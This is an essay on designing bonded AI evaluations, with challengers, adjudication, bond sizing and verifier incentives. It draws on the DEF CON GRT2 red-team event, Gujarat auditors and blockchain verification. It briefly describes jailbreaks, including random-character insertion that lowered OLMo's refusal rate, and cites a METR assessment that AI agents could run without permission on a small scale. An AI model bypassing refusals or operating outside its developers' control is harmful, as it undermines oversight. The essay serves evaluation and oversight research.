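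Nobody knows in advance how many challengers will come forward. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking claims about AI research agents, handles this by setting an error budget beforehand and using up part of it with every confirmatory audit started, even if the audit is never finished. In a bonded evaluation, the first confirmatory run might get a 0.5% chance of a false rejection, the second 0.25%, the third 0.125%, and so on, which keeps the total below 1% however many runs there are. But later challengers then need stronger evidence, so an evaluator's friend might try to use up the budget early. Requiring 19 failures before a confirmatory run makes that harder.

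### People paid to correct a model card

The closest real trial was Generative Red Team 2, held in August 2024 at the hacking conference DEF CON. It was organized by AI Village, which runs the conference's AI program. Participants earned money by showing that a model's documentation needed changing. They did much of what a challenger would do, except that nobody posted a bond and the claims came from the model's developer rather than an outside evaluator.

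The model was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and answers. Their documentation had to be rewritten first. A model card usually lists benchmark scores without saying what the model is for, and McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) argue in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that nobody can report a flaw against such a card because it states no intent that the model could violate. The new card added intended uses and some specific figures. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's CSET, reports in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the card said the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. The organizers deliberately left out detail and made some of the card's claims impossible to meet.

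According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants produced 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The criteria in AI Village's *Rubric* were whether a report showed a violation of the model card, whether a published evaluation already covered the behavior, and whether the data supported the argument. Judges also told participants to quote the passage they disputed and compare the failure rate it implied with the rate they had observed.

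Most participants came from computer security, where one working attack proves a flaw, and many submitted single prompts that had produced a harmful answer. AI Village had warned against this in June in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, because a vendor can dismiss any one example as a statistical accident. After half a day of judging, the organizers raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500 for a report that required a change to the card, and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that violated it, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. The judges reviewed every report again and paid more than 20 bounties.

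Most of those went to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The $50 tier kept newcomers interested, but participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for it. AI Village pointed out that finding one failure in a system that behaves properly 99% of the time takes only about 100 tries on average. At the end of the first day, the organizers barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier, so anyone submitting one had to show a general failure and compete for $500. They also began asking for at least 20 different prompts, and for reports in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean.

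The higher standard changed how people worked. Dustin Farley, who describes the event in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, was new to the field and had to ask what a model card was. He ran 20 prompts 25 times each, then larger sets. One of his reports led the developers to add to the model card that inserting random characters into malicious requests could cut the refusal rate from 90% to between 66% and 72%. He won two $500 bounties, seven of $50 and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work, $2,350 in all. Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report by showing that OLMo readily summarized laws that did not exist. He had eight such prompts when the judges asked for 20. The developers then changed the card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice.

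Neither report disproved a figure on the card as written. Farley's showed that the 90% rate did not hold for altered prompts, and Shea-Blymyer's concerned a use the card had not mentioned. The rubric favored such reports because it required stronger proof to contradict an existing evaluation and suggested that participants "add a twist" instead. The trial is therefore better evidence that outsiders will find omissions in an evaluation than that they will disprove its claims.

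The judges had also expected WildGuard to block flagged requests outright, but they discovered that the event's setup sent those requests back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse. OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Participants did not know about this setup, and many of their reports reflected the weak connection between the two models rather than a fault in either one. If an evaluator had posted a bond on a claim about a system that blocked flagged requests outright, the two sides could have spent the whole dispute arguing about different systems.

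A "vendor panel" from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged each report first, and participants could appeal to the organizers. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel's rule was that a bounty gets paid if the documentation changes. McGregor and colleagues compare adjudicating each report to a small peer review, and the panel sent most reports back at the first stage. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their unsuccessful attempts, and spot checks caught several participants whose arguments did not match their data.

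The panel appears to have been generous with its time and willing to concede. But the model's developers had invited criticism, and a mistaken award cost at most a few hundred dollars. A panel from a company with $1,000,000 at stake would have a strong reason to reject the same reports, so a bonded scheme needs an independent adjudicator.

### Why a bond encourages vague and narrow claims

An evaluator with money at stake gains by signing statements that nobody can disprove. It can make them vague, such as "low risk", or so narrow that they hardly matter, such as a statement only that the model refused 992 of 1,000 listed prompts on one afternoon. It can also lower the threshold. If the evaluator in the running example attests to 98% instead of 99%, the challenger's 20 failures in 1,000 no longer count against the claim, because that is the expected result when the true rate is exactly 98%.

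The DEF CON event led to narrower claims even without a bond. After the report on invented laws, the developers disclaimed legal advice and left the model unchanged. McGregor and colleagues recommend that any organization unprepared to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. This is reasonable advice for a developer, and explicit warnings help users. But an evaluator with a bond would have a financial reason to disclaim every use that might cause trouble, including the ones its readers care about most.

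The most direct way to prevent evasive claims is to have someone other than the evaluator write them. A regulator, insurer or large customer could publish a standard set of statements with specific thresholds, and evaluators could sign or decline each one. If the public could see which statements an evaluator had declined, an evasive attestation would be easy to recognize. McGregor and colleagues suggest something similar for model cards, which would list the uses for which there is evidence of safety and treat all other uses as unsupported.

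Another approach is to limit how weak claims can be used. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to require an inventory of every safety claim in a paper, with its scope and the evidence needed to check it. If nobody may examine that evidence even in confidence, the authors could mention the claim as background but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. A regulator could adopt the same rule for bonded evaluations and ignore any judgment of "low risk" that does not rest on listed, bonded statements, so evaluators would get credit only if they risked losing money on those statements.

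A scheme could also pay for omissions, as the DEF CON event did. That money should come from a separate fund, because an evaluator who left something out has not necessarily said anything false. AI Village planned to go further in its next event, *Generative Red Team 3*, and pay for proof that evaluations themselves are incomplete or contain errors. In 2024 the organizers had assumed that the evaluations behind the model card were accurate, but they found that faulty ones could give false assurance. No results from the new event seem to have appeared. Judging omissions would be harder than counting failures, because the adjudicator would have to decide what a competent evaluation should have covered.

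## How large the bond must be, who posts it and how long it stays at risk

An evaluator can sign a precise, checkable attestation while knowing it is false. Whether a bond prevents this depends on what the evaluator gains if the lie succeeds, how likely a challenger is to expose it, and how much the evaluator then loses.

### When honesty pays

Suppose the evaluator in the running example finds that the model refuses only 97% of the dangerous requests, but considers attesting to 99% anyway. Let G stand for its gain from a false pass, such as the profit on future work for a grateful developer. The detection rate p is the chance that a challenger proves the attestation wrong in time. If nobody does, the evaluator gains G. If somebody does, it gains nothing and forfeits the bond B. Its average profit from lying is therefore

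(1 − p) × G − p × B

An honest verdict brings neither this gain nor this loss. Honesty pays at least as well as lying when the figure above is zero or less, which means when

p ≥ G / (G + B)

If G is $300,000 and B is $1,000,000, the right-hand side is 23%. Solving the same condition for B shows that a detection rate of p requires a bond of G × (1 − p) / p.

| Detection rate | Bond needed if a false pass is worth $300,000 | Bond needed if it is worth $50 million |
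|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.7 million | $450 million |
| 23% | $1 million | $167 million |
| 50% | $300,000 | $50 million |
| 90% | $33,000 | $5.6 million |

The last column applies to a developer that would earn $50 million from launching on time, or an evaluator with the same amount at stake. A $1 million bond would deter either only if challengers exposed 98% of false passes. Raising that share from 10% to 50% cuts the required bond to a ninth, so money may be better spent on making evaluations easier to check than on larger bonds.

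If the evaluator keeps its gain after a challenger exposes it, as it would with a fee paid in advance, the required detection rate becomes G/B, or 30% in the first example. Damage to the evaluator's reputation lowers the required rate because it adds to the loss.

A bond that deters an evaluator from lying may not deter it from signing an attestation it is unsure about. Suppose the detection rate is 40%. An evaluator that knows its attestation is false has a 40% chance of losing the bond, which is above the 23% needed to deter it. But an evaluator that thinks the attestation is equally likely to be true or false has only a 20% chance of losing the bond, so it still profits on average by signing. The detection rate would have to reach 46% to deter it.

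### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that stakes change what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. From 1996, the state required heavily polluting plants to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions. Auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports, but the threat was weak because the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, which suggests auditors often skipped measurements.

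*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial run with the regulator at 473 plants. At about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

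Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the trial. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, made nearly all the reduction.

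The trial can't show how much of this came from putting money at stake, because the researchers introduced most of the changes together. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when pay for accuracy began, but Duflo and colleagues had not randomized that change separately. They doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeated readings.

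The Gujarat auditors posted no bond and could lose at most 17,500 rupees of their fee per audit for inaccuracy. They were checked by hired inspectors who had a physical quantity to measure, not by outsiders hoping for a reward. The trial shows that reporting can change greatly with only modest sums at stake when auditors expect checks and no longer depend on their clients. An AI scheme could copy the inspections by paying a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of all attested tests. If those repeats caught every false pass they covered, the detection rate would be at least 20% even without challengers, and a bond of $1.2 million would offset a $300,000 gain.

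### Fraud, carelessness and honest mistakes

Many wrong attestations will come from evaluators who acted in good faith but tested too little or made a mistake that any competent tester might have made. A bond encourages more testing only if the extra work costs less than the losses it prevents.

Suppose an evaluator can spend an extra $50,000 on testing, which cuts its error rate from 10% to 4%, and challengers expose half of all wrong attestations. With a $1 million bond, an evaluator that skips the extra testing forfeits an average of $50,000 per attestation. One that does the testing forfeits an average of $20,000 but also spends $50,000 on the testing, for a total of $70,000. The less careful evaluator can therefore charge $20,000 less and win the contract. The extra testing saves an evaluator money only if the bond exceeds about $1.7 million.

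But a larger bond also costs careful evaluators more. At $3 million, the careful evaluator in this example would forfeit an average of $60,000 per attestation for mistakes it could not avoid. If it knows its own error rate, it has to charge for that risk or stop signing. An overconfident competitor doesn't charge for the risk, so it wins the work until it loses a bond. Heavy penalties can therefore drive out the evaluators that judge their own error rates most realistically.

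One remedy is for the evaluator to forfeit the whole bond for fraud, part of it for carelessness and a small fraction for an honest mistake. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditors if they follow established best practice. A bonded scheme could similarly protect an evaluator that registered its method in advance, followed it and published its failure counts.

The drawbacks of graded penalties are that the adjudicator has to judge the evaluator's conduct as well as its result, and that challengers earn less. If an honest mistake costs the evaluator a tenth of a $1 million bond, a challenger with a 50% share receives $50,000, only $10,000 more than the $40,000 cost of checking in the running example. The challenger can't know beforehand which kind of error it will find. A separate fund could top up the challenger's reward so that only the evaluator's penalty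 depends on fault.

### Why evaluators would warn too often

The bond in the running example penalizes only a false "safe" verdict. Suppose a regulator also removes the reward for leniency by paying evaluators the same fee whatever they conclude. An evaluator that is 95% sure a model meets the 99% threshold has a 5% chance of being wrong. If challengers expose half of all errors, signing a "safe" verdict costs it $25,000 on average and reporting a failure costs nothing. It will therefore warn about models it believes are safe. Developers would face needless delays, and readers would learn to ignore the warnings.

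The scheme can correct this by charging a smaller penalty, A, for a false warning. Let x be the evaluator's doubt, its own estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe. If challengers catch both kinds of error equally often, signing costs x × p × B on average and warning costs (1 − x) × p × A. Signing is cheaper when

x < A / (A + B)

With B at $1 million and A at $100,000, the evaluator signs when its doubt is below 9%. A regulator that wanted more cautious verdicts could lower A. Developers would probably bring most of the challenges to false warnings. They can test their own models freely, so they would catch more false warnings than outsiders catch false passes, and A should then be even lower.

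### Bounties and revocable payments

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways for a government to pay private regulators that inspect AI companies. A careful regulator spends more and has some chance of detecting unsafe development. In the simplest version of the model, a lax one detects nothing. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. Under a revocable payment, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", every regulator is paid but has to return the money if it missed an unsafe company.

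The companies can see how careful their regulator is before they decide how to behave. The table shows a regulator's profit under the values used in the main simulations, where careful work costs 1, the payment is 1.2 and a careful regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies.

| What the AI companies do | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Revocable payment, careful regulator | Revocable payment, lax regulator |
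|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only under a careful regulator | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because Bova and colleagues expect companies to adjust their behavior to the scrutiny they face. Under the bounty, a careful regulator that deters unsafe behavior has nobody to catch, so it loses its investment. In the simulations, regulators learn to be lax and companies remain unsafe. Revocable payments reward careful regulators for deterring unsafe behavior, and many regulators become careful. But when companies always behave safely, a lax regulator earns more than a careful one under either system, so standards can slip again.

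This is theory rather than evidence about real regulators. It also assumes that the government discovers every unsafe company a regulator misses, whereas a bonded scheme would depend on challengers to find the evaluator's mistakes. In the model, larger payments also keep regulators careful even where the risks are low, which slows companies down for little benefit.

A revocable payment works like a bond that the payer posts. A client could hold an evaluator's fee in escrow until the challenge period ends, so the evaluator would not have to put up its own money. The amount at risk could then not exceed the fee.

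### Who could afford to post a bond

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent $8.2 million in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. A single $1 million bond would have tied up nearly a fifth of those assets, and a $50 million bond would have been more than nine times their size. METR reported no income from services that year, so its gain from a lenient verdict would have been continued access to models rather than a fee, which makes G harder to estimate.

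Other nonprofits in the field work on a similar scale. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI, the think tank Miles Brundage founded to develop auditing standards, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 toward a goal of $13 million, which was meant to support 14 staff for two years. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, up from $8.5 million in April 2025. Even the larger grant would cover less than half of a $50 million bond, and donors who pay for research may not want their money to go to a challenger.

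Developers could afford such bonds, and they have the most to gain from a false pass. But a developer controls access to its model, so it could protect its bond by making the model hard for outsiders to test. If only the developer posts a bond, the evaluator that signed the attestation loses nothing when it is proved wrong. If the developer lent the evaluator money for a bond, that would create the financial dependence that Anthropic wants evaluators to avoid. Each party could instead post a bond based on its own gain from a false pass. At a 50% detection rate, the evaluator would post $300,000 and the developer $50 million.

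Insurance would let a small evaluator post a large bond by paying a premium, but it would weaken the deterrent, because B in the deterrence condition is only what the evaluator itself loses. If an insurer covers all but $100,000 of a $1 million bond, the detection rate needed to deter a $300,000 lie rises from 23% to 75%. An insurer that raised premiums after a forfeiture would restore some of the deterrent. The insurance market is also unsettled, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

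### Sherlock and the Euler theft

Evaluators could also pool their money. Sherlock, a firm that audits smart contracts, has tried something similar. It collected dollar-backed digital tokens from outside investors for fixed terms, such as six or twelve months. If a thief exploited code that Sherlock covered, up to half of an investor's money could go toward the loss. In return, investors received a share of customers' premiums, interest, and tokens that Sherlock issued.

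Euler, a lending service on Ethereum and one of the customers, announced a $10 million arrangement under which Sherlock had audited its code and covered it from launch. In March 2023 an attacker stole $197 million through a flaw that Sherlock had missed. Euler's cover was capped at $7 million, but Sherlock also limited each policy in proportion to the size of its pool, so it agreed to pay $4.5 million, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). Sherlock called this the first time an auditor had paid back millions of dollars for a missed flaw.

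The payment came to about 2% of the loss, and Sherlock did not bear all of it. Nexus Mutual, a group whose members insure one another against such thefts, had sold cover to Sherlock. It rejected Sherlock's first claim, which had not subtracted a $500,000 deductible, then paid $1 million, according to Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit*. Euler's users got their money from recovered funds instead. Almost a month after the theft, they could claim shares of about $223 million, according to CoinDesk's *Euler Finance Lets Users Redeem Recovered Funds Following $200M Theft* (2023).

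Nexus Mutual then asked nine of its members to return the money it had paid them for Euler losses, and eight agreed. Asking for repayment makes sense for insurance, which compensates people for losses. A bond penalizes a wrong verdict, so the evaluator should forfeit it even if someone later reverses the harm.

Another difference from the proposed scheme is that Sherlock's cover paid the customer after a theft. Sherlock also offered a $500,000 bounty to anyone who reported a critical flaw in Euler, but the attacker took the $197 million instead. A challenger's reward would have to attract people who find a flaw and don't want to exploit it.

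Investors in Sherlock's pool whose term ended before a payout could withdraw and escape the loss, even if the theft had already happened, according to Sherlock's *Payout Flow*. To prevent this, an evaluators' pool would have to keep money locked from signing until every dispute was over. One event can also cause losses on several commitments at once. Sherlock reported in 2022 that an outsider had found a flaw in the way its pool earned interest through Euler, a service it also covered. An AI pool would face this problem if its members relied on the same faulty benchmark, or if it invested in the developers they were judging.

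By January 2026 Sherlock was offering far less cover, at most $500,000 for code in which its audit found no serious flaws. The limit falls as the audit finds more flaws, and in a private audit a single high-severity flaw lowers it to $150,000. This is reasonable, since code with many known flaws probably contains others, but it also gives customers a reason to prefer an audit that finds little. Sherlock doesn't promise that the money will be available, and it warns that its cover is not insurance and that users should not assume anyone will repay them.

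Tying up capital is also expensive. At one point Sherlock advertised a return of about 20% a year to investors, half of it in its own tokens, which did not yet trade on any exchange. At that rate, locking up $1 million would cost an evaluator about $33,000 for 60 days and $200,000 for a year, even if nobody challenged the attestation.

### How long the money should stay at risk

Leading developers now release models weeks apart, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. Yet some errors, like those in FrontierMath, take more than a year to find, and testers often learn how to draw out a model's abilities only months after its release. Sixty days is a long time for a developer to wait to launch, even though challengers may need longer to get better methods.

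Delaying release until the challenge period ends is safest for the public. Current practice leaves no time for this. Outside evaluators have often tested the final version shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). If rivals will overtake a model in six months, a 60-day delay takes up a third of its time in the lead, so few developers would accept one unless the law required it. Developers would also have to give challengers access to an unreleased model. A delay would not address the harm a model could do inside the company before release, which Apollo Research counts among the most severe risks.

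Provisional release avoids the wait by letting the developer launch at once and restrict the model if a challenge succeeds. This can work only for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Even then, the public bears the risk while the challenge is open.

Keeping part of the bond at risk for longer deals better with late discoveries. The evaluator could recover 80% after 60 days and leave the other 20% at risk for the rest of the year. At Sherlock's advertised rate, tying up the capital for a $1 million bond would then cost about $66,000, a third of the cost of locking up the whole sum for a year. But the developer would have to keep the tested version available for a year so that challengers could examine it.

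The rules would also have to say which discoveries lead to forfeiture. Suppose an evaluator rules out a behavior in March, and in October a researcher invents a technique that makes the model do it. The evaluator may have used every method known in March, so forfeiture would punish it for missing something it had no way to find. In such cases, the scheme could require a public correction and pay the researcher from a separate fund. It could reserve forfeiture for claims that methods available at the time of the evaluation would have disproved.

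An evaluator can remain liable for an attestation after it expires. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them fails. If a developer removes a safety filter, nobody should keep relying on a test that included it. The evaluator should still be liable if the attestation was false when signed.

Frequent assessments would make any single verdict matter less. In 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not hide a large operation from an active company investigation. It expected more robust operations to become substantially more plausible within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that repeating such company-wide assessments looks much more promising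 for risks of this kind than judging each model once at release. But an evaluator that posted a $1 million bond every three months and left each one at risk for a year would have $4 million locked up at any time, about three quarters of what METR owned at the end of 2024.

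## Why anyone would check a verdict that is probably right

A bond deters lying only if somebody is likely to check the attestation. Checking costs money every time but earns a reward only when the attestation is wrong, so the more honest evaluators are, the less it pays to check them. Ed Felten, co-founder of Offchain Labs, has made this argument. A reader on an Ethereum research forum, in *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, compared it to paying officers only for the crimes they solve, which would leave nobody willing to do the job. Once outsiders stop checking, an evaluator can lie without risk. Researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma.

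In the running example, a successful challenger receives $500,000 and checking costs $40,000. If q is the chance that the attestation is wrong, a lone challenger earns on average

q × αB − c = q × $500,000 − $40,000

A challenger breaks even when the error rate q is 8%. The formula assumes that checking always reveals the truth, so the challenger never loses a deposit on a failed dispute. If three challengers check and compete for one prize, each can expect a third of it, and the break-even error rate rises to 24%.

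Nobody motivated by money will check an evaluator whose error rate is below the break-even rate. Checking an evaluator that errs 10% of the time is worthwhile because the average reward is $50,000, but if a more careful evaluator errs only 4% of the time, the average reward drops to $20,000, which is too little. This would do little harm as long as the evaluator stayed careful, but if it decided to lie, its good record would discourage anyone from checking.

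### Why neither side can settle into a habit

Suppose again that an evaluator gains $300,000 from a false pass and makes no honest mistakes. If it never lies, challengers lose $40,000 on every check, so they stop checking. The evaluator can then lie without being caught, so it starts lying. That makes checking profitable again, so challengers return and the evaluator has to stop lying. Whatever fixed strategies the two sides choose, one of them would do better by changing, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

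Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no scheme of rewards and penalties can make it best for both sides always to be honest if checkers can report only "pass" or "fail", honest claims always pass, and checking costs anything.

The outcome is stable only if evaluators sometimes lie and challengers sometimes check. Evaluators lie 8% of the time, which leaves challengers indifferent to checking. Challengers check 23% of the time, the rate from the deterrence condition, which leaves evaluators indifferent to lying. About 6% of attestations are then false and uncaught. These rates make more sense as averages over many attestations than as random choices about each one, with checking falling off in quiet periods and picking up after a scandal.

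| Rules | Evaluators lie | Challengers check | False and uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 8% | 23% | 6.2% |
| Bond raised to $3 million | 2.7% | 9% | 2.4% |
| Challenger's share raised to 80% | 5% | 23% | 3.8% |
| Checking cost cut to $4,000 | 0.8% | 23% | 0.6% |

Each side's behavior depends on the other side's payoffs. A larger reward for challengers therefore reduces lying rather than increasing checking, because checking is worthwhile even when lies are rarer. A larger bond reduces checking, because less checking is enough to deter evaluators from lying.

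Honest mistakes reduce the rate of deliberate lying. If 3% of attestations are wrong by accident, only another 5% are lies. If accidents alone exceed 8%, a lone challenger checks every attestation and lying is never worthwhile. The dilemma therefore arises only as evaluations get better, so a new scheme might run for some time before encountering it.

### What the rollup models add

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, modeled this problem for systems like Arbitrum. In their basic model, a claimant makes a claim and a checker can check it at cost C. A checker who finds a false claim takes the claimant's whole deposit, R. A checker who doesn't check a false claim loses its own deposit, L, and the claimant gains U. The model leaves out reputation, altruism and outside funding. False claims then occur at a rate of C/(R + L), and checks at a rate of U/(R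 + U). *opML* (2024), a proposal for running machine-learning models off the blockchain, contains the same formula for the rate of false claims.

Mamageishvili and Felten's example sets C at $1, R at $1 million, L at $100,000 and U at $1 billion. A single checker looks 99.9% of the time, and about 1 claim in 1.1 million is false. With twelve checkers, each looks 44% of the time. The chance that at least one looks stays the same, but false claims rise to about 1 in 190,000 because checkers expect to share the reward. They therefore recommend having as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case one goes offline.

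These rates are tiny because a check costs a millionth of the reward. In the running example, a check costs about a twelfth of the reward, and the same reasoning gives about one lie in twelve attestations. A rollup can probably tolerate the verifier's dilemma at its level of costs, but an AI evaluation scheme could not.

*On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*, by Jiasun Li of George Mason University, reaches a similar result with a simpler model. Li assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even when caught, so challengers in the running example must check 30% of the time instead of 23%. The lying rate is again 8%. Li also concludes that if there are enough challengers, they all give up and every attacker attacks. In the running example this would take 13 challengers, because a thirteenth of $500,000 is less than $40,000. This conclusion is doubtful, because under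 Li's own payoffs a challenger who checked after everyone else had given up would collect the whole reward. Challengers who decide independently and check only occasionally rarely have to share the reward, so with three of them the lying rate rises only from 8% to 8.7%.

Both models suggest that checkers should be paid for checking as well as for catching lies. Mamageishvili and Felten show that if checkers must report their results at random intervals, and lose a deposit when they can't, all of them will check every time. The average payment can be close to the cost of the work. Li agrees that this kind of fix is possible in principle, but points out that somebody has to fund it when there are no cheats to fine.

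*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) adds that a challenger may file a dispute without checking first. In the running example, a blind challenge risks a $10,000 deposit to win $500,000, so it would be profitable at any error rate above 2% if the adjudicator did all the investigating. An AI evaluation scheme should therefore require challengers to submit evidence, such as the 19 failures in 1,000 prompts that qualify a challenge for a confirmatory run.

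### Planting errors for challengers to find

If evaluators make too few errors to keep challengers interested, the scheme can add some deliberately. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes how TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations from Ethereum, does this. The solver of each task commits to two answers, one right and one wrong. Random numbers that nobody could have known beforehand then determine which one the solver must publish. About once in a thousand tasks it is the wrong one, and anyone who reports it wins a jackpot. The solver then reveals the right answer, so the customer still receives it.

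Suppose an AI scheme planted a false attestation one time in ten and paid the usual $500,000 to whoever exposed it. A lone challenger would earn an average of $50,000 per attestation checked, or $10,000 after costs, even if the evaluator never erred, so checking would always pay. If three challengers each decided independently whether to check, each would check about a fifth of attestations, and at least one of them would check about half. That is still more than twice the 23% needed to deter a $300,000 lie.

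The money would have to come from a fee on attestations, because an evaluator should not forfeit its bond for an error it planted on instructions. The fee would be $50,000, more than the $40,000 it would cost to hire someone to check every attestation. The extra money buys evidence that somebody actually checked, and it lets anyone compete to do the checking. TrueBit's designers estimated that a customer of their scheme would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the task.

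*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) analyzes a program that pays outsiders to find software flaws. It concludes that planting a single flaw is enough to draw more people into searching for real ones. Planting helps most when the budget is low or real flaws are likely, and the organizer can adjust how hard the planted flaw is to find.

Planted errors have to stay secret, because anyone who knows which errors are planted can collect the reward without checking anything. The TrueBit paper calls the attraction of these prizes the system's "Achilles' heel". Landis argues that if only certain operators plant errors, challengers will check those operators and ignore the rest. An AI scheme would therefore have to require every evaluator to take part and choose the false attestations at random.

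### Keeping planted errors away from the public

TrueBit's customers wait for the challenge period to end, so a planted error never reaches them. An AI attestation might be public throughout its 60-day challenge period. If the developer has already released the model, hospitals, insurers and regulators could be relying on a "safe" verdict that is deliberately false. They would know that one verdict in ten was planted but not which, so they could not sensibly act on any. A planted warning about a safe model would do less direct harm but could make its developer lose customers.

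One solution is to publish nothing until the challenge period is over. Another is to give challengers models under code names, mixed with decoys that no customer will ever use. The planted errors would then concern only the decoys. This would work only if challengers couldn't recognize the models, and they may recognize a well-known one by its style.

The scheme could also plant something harmless in the evidence for checkers to find, without changing the verdict. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for people who check that someone trained an AI model as promised. The trainer commits in advance to hidden markers, called flags, and a checker earns money by finding them. *SEDULity* (2025), which builds on the idea, mixes a random flag into the starting number for each stage of training, which leaves the training valid. A checker can identify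 a stage's flag by repeating the stage, but not by approving it without looking.

An evaluator could similarly alter the grades on 5 of its 1,024 published answers, deposit a sealed list of the changes, and state the correct total in the attestation so that nobody is misled about the model. A challenger who reread the answers would find the altered grades, but that would only prove that someone had read the file. The planted errors would not encourage anyone to check whether the model had seen the test in training, or whether the test had run under the wrong conditions.

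### Proof of work done, and retainers

A scheme can also test the checkers directly. In the version described by Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, a rollup occasionally picks one registered checker at random and asks for two codes that combine to form the code the proposer has just published. Anyone who has processed the transactions already has them. A checker who doesn't answer in time pays a penalty. Everyone keeps checking as long as

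cost of checking one claim ≤ chance of being tested × penalty

Lee estimates that running a checking computer costs $200 to $600 a month and uses the higher figure, about 14 cents per ten-minute round. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, the rollup needs to run a test in only 0.28% of rounds, so each checker faces one about every 75 days. The condition doesn't include the reward for catching fraud, so when everyone is honest, only the penalty keeps checkers working.

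*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that pays standing checkers, called watchtowers, a kind of retainer. Each watchtower combines its record of the computation with a secret key to produce a number, and is paid if that number is below a set threshold. The key makes each proof different, so one watchtower can't copy another's. Ten operators ran the system on an Ethereum test network. But Sheng and colleagues found that watchtowers would profit by sharing one set of results, so they added a reward for any participant who secretly reported the arrangement.

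Arbitrum doesn't pay anyone for checking, and it mentions attention tests only as a possible future addition. It did propose a service fee for people who post results, about equal to the 3% to 4% a year that Ethereum's validators earn on their deposits. The fee compensates those who post results for tying up their money and doesn't require proof that they checked anyone else's work.

These tests depend on two honest checkers getting identical results, which they will if they regrade stored answers with a fixed program, but not if they put new prompts to a model that answers partly at random. For judgments without an answer key, Zhao and colleagues combine planted flags with a comparison of two checkers' reports, and set the payments so that a checker who guesses can't expect to profit. Their proof covers two checkers and assumes, for each, that the other is honest.

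A retainer can also drive volunteers away. Mamageishvili and Felten consider an outsider who has posted no deposit and could check claims alongside one bonded checker. The outsider never checks, because the bonded checker will probably find any false claim first. Hiring one standing checker for AI evaluations could thus leave no one else checking.

### Random re-examination

Alternatively, a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of attestations, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. If the repeats catch every false pass they cover, re-examining 23% of attestations deters a lie worth $300,000. This costs about $9,200 per attestation, less than a fifth of the cost of planting errors in one attestation in ten. The cost rises with the stakes. With $50 million to gain and a $1 million bond, the second evaluator would have to repeat 98% of tests. Landis notes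 the same limit for rollups, where the possible theft is far larger than the deposit.

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, apply random repeats to companies that run AI models for customers. A second server occasionally receives the same request, and if the two answers differ, a vote decides which server cheated. Honesty is the best policy when the chance of a repeat exceeds

C / ((1 − r) × (R + S))

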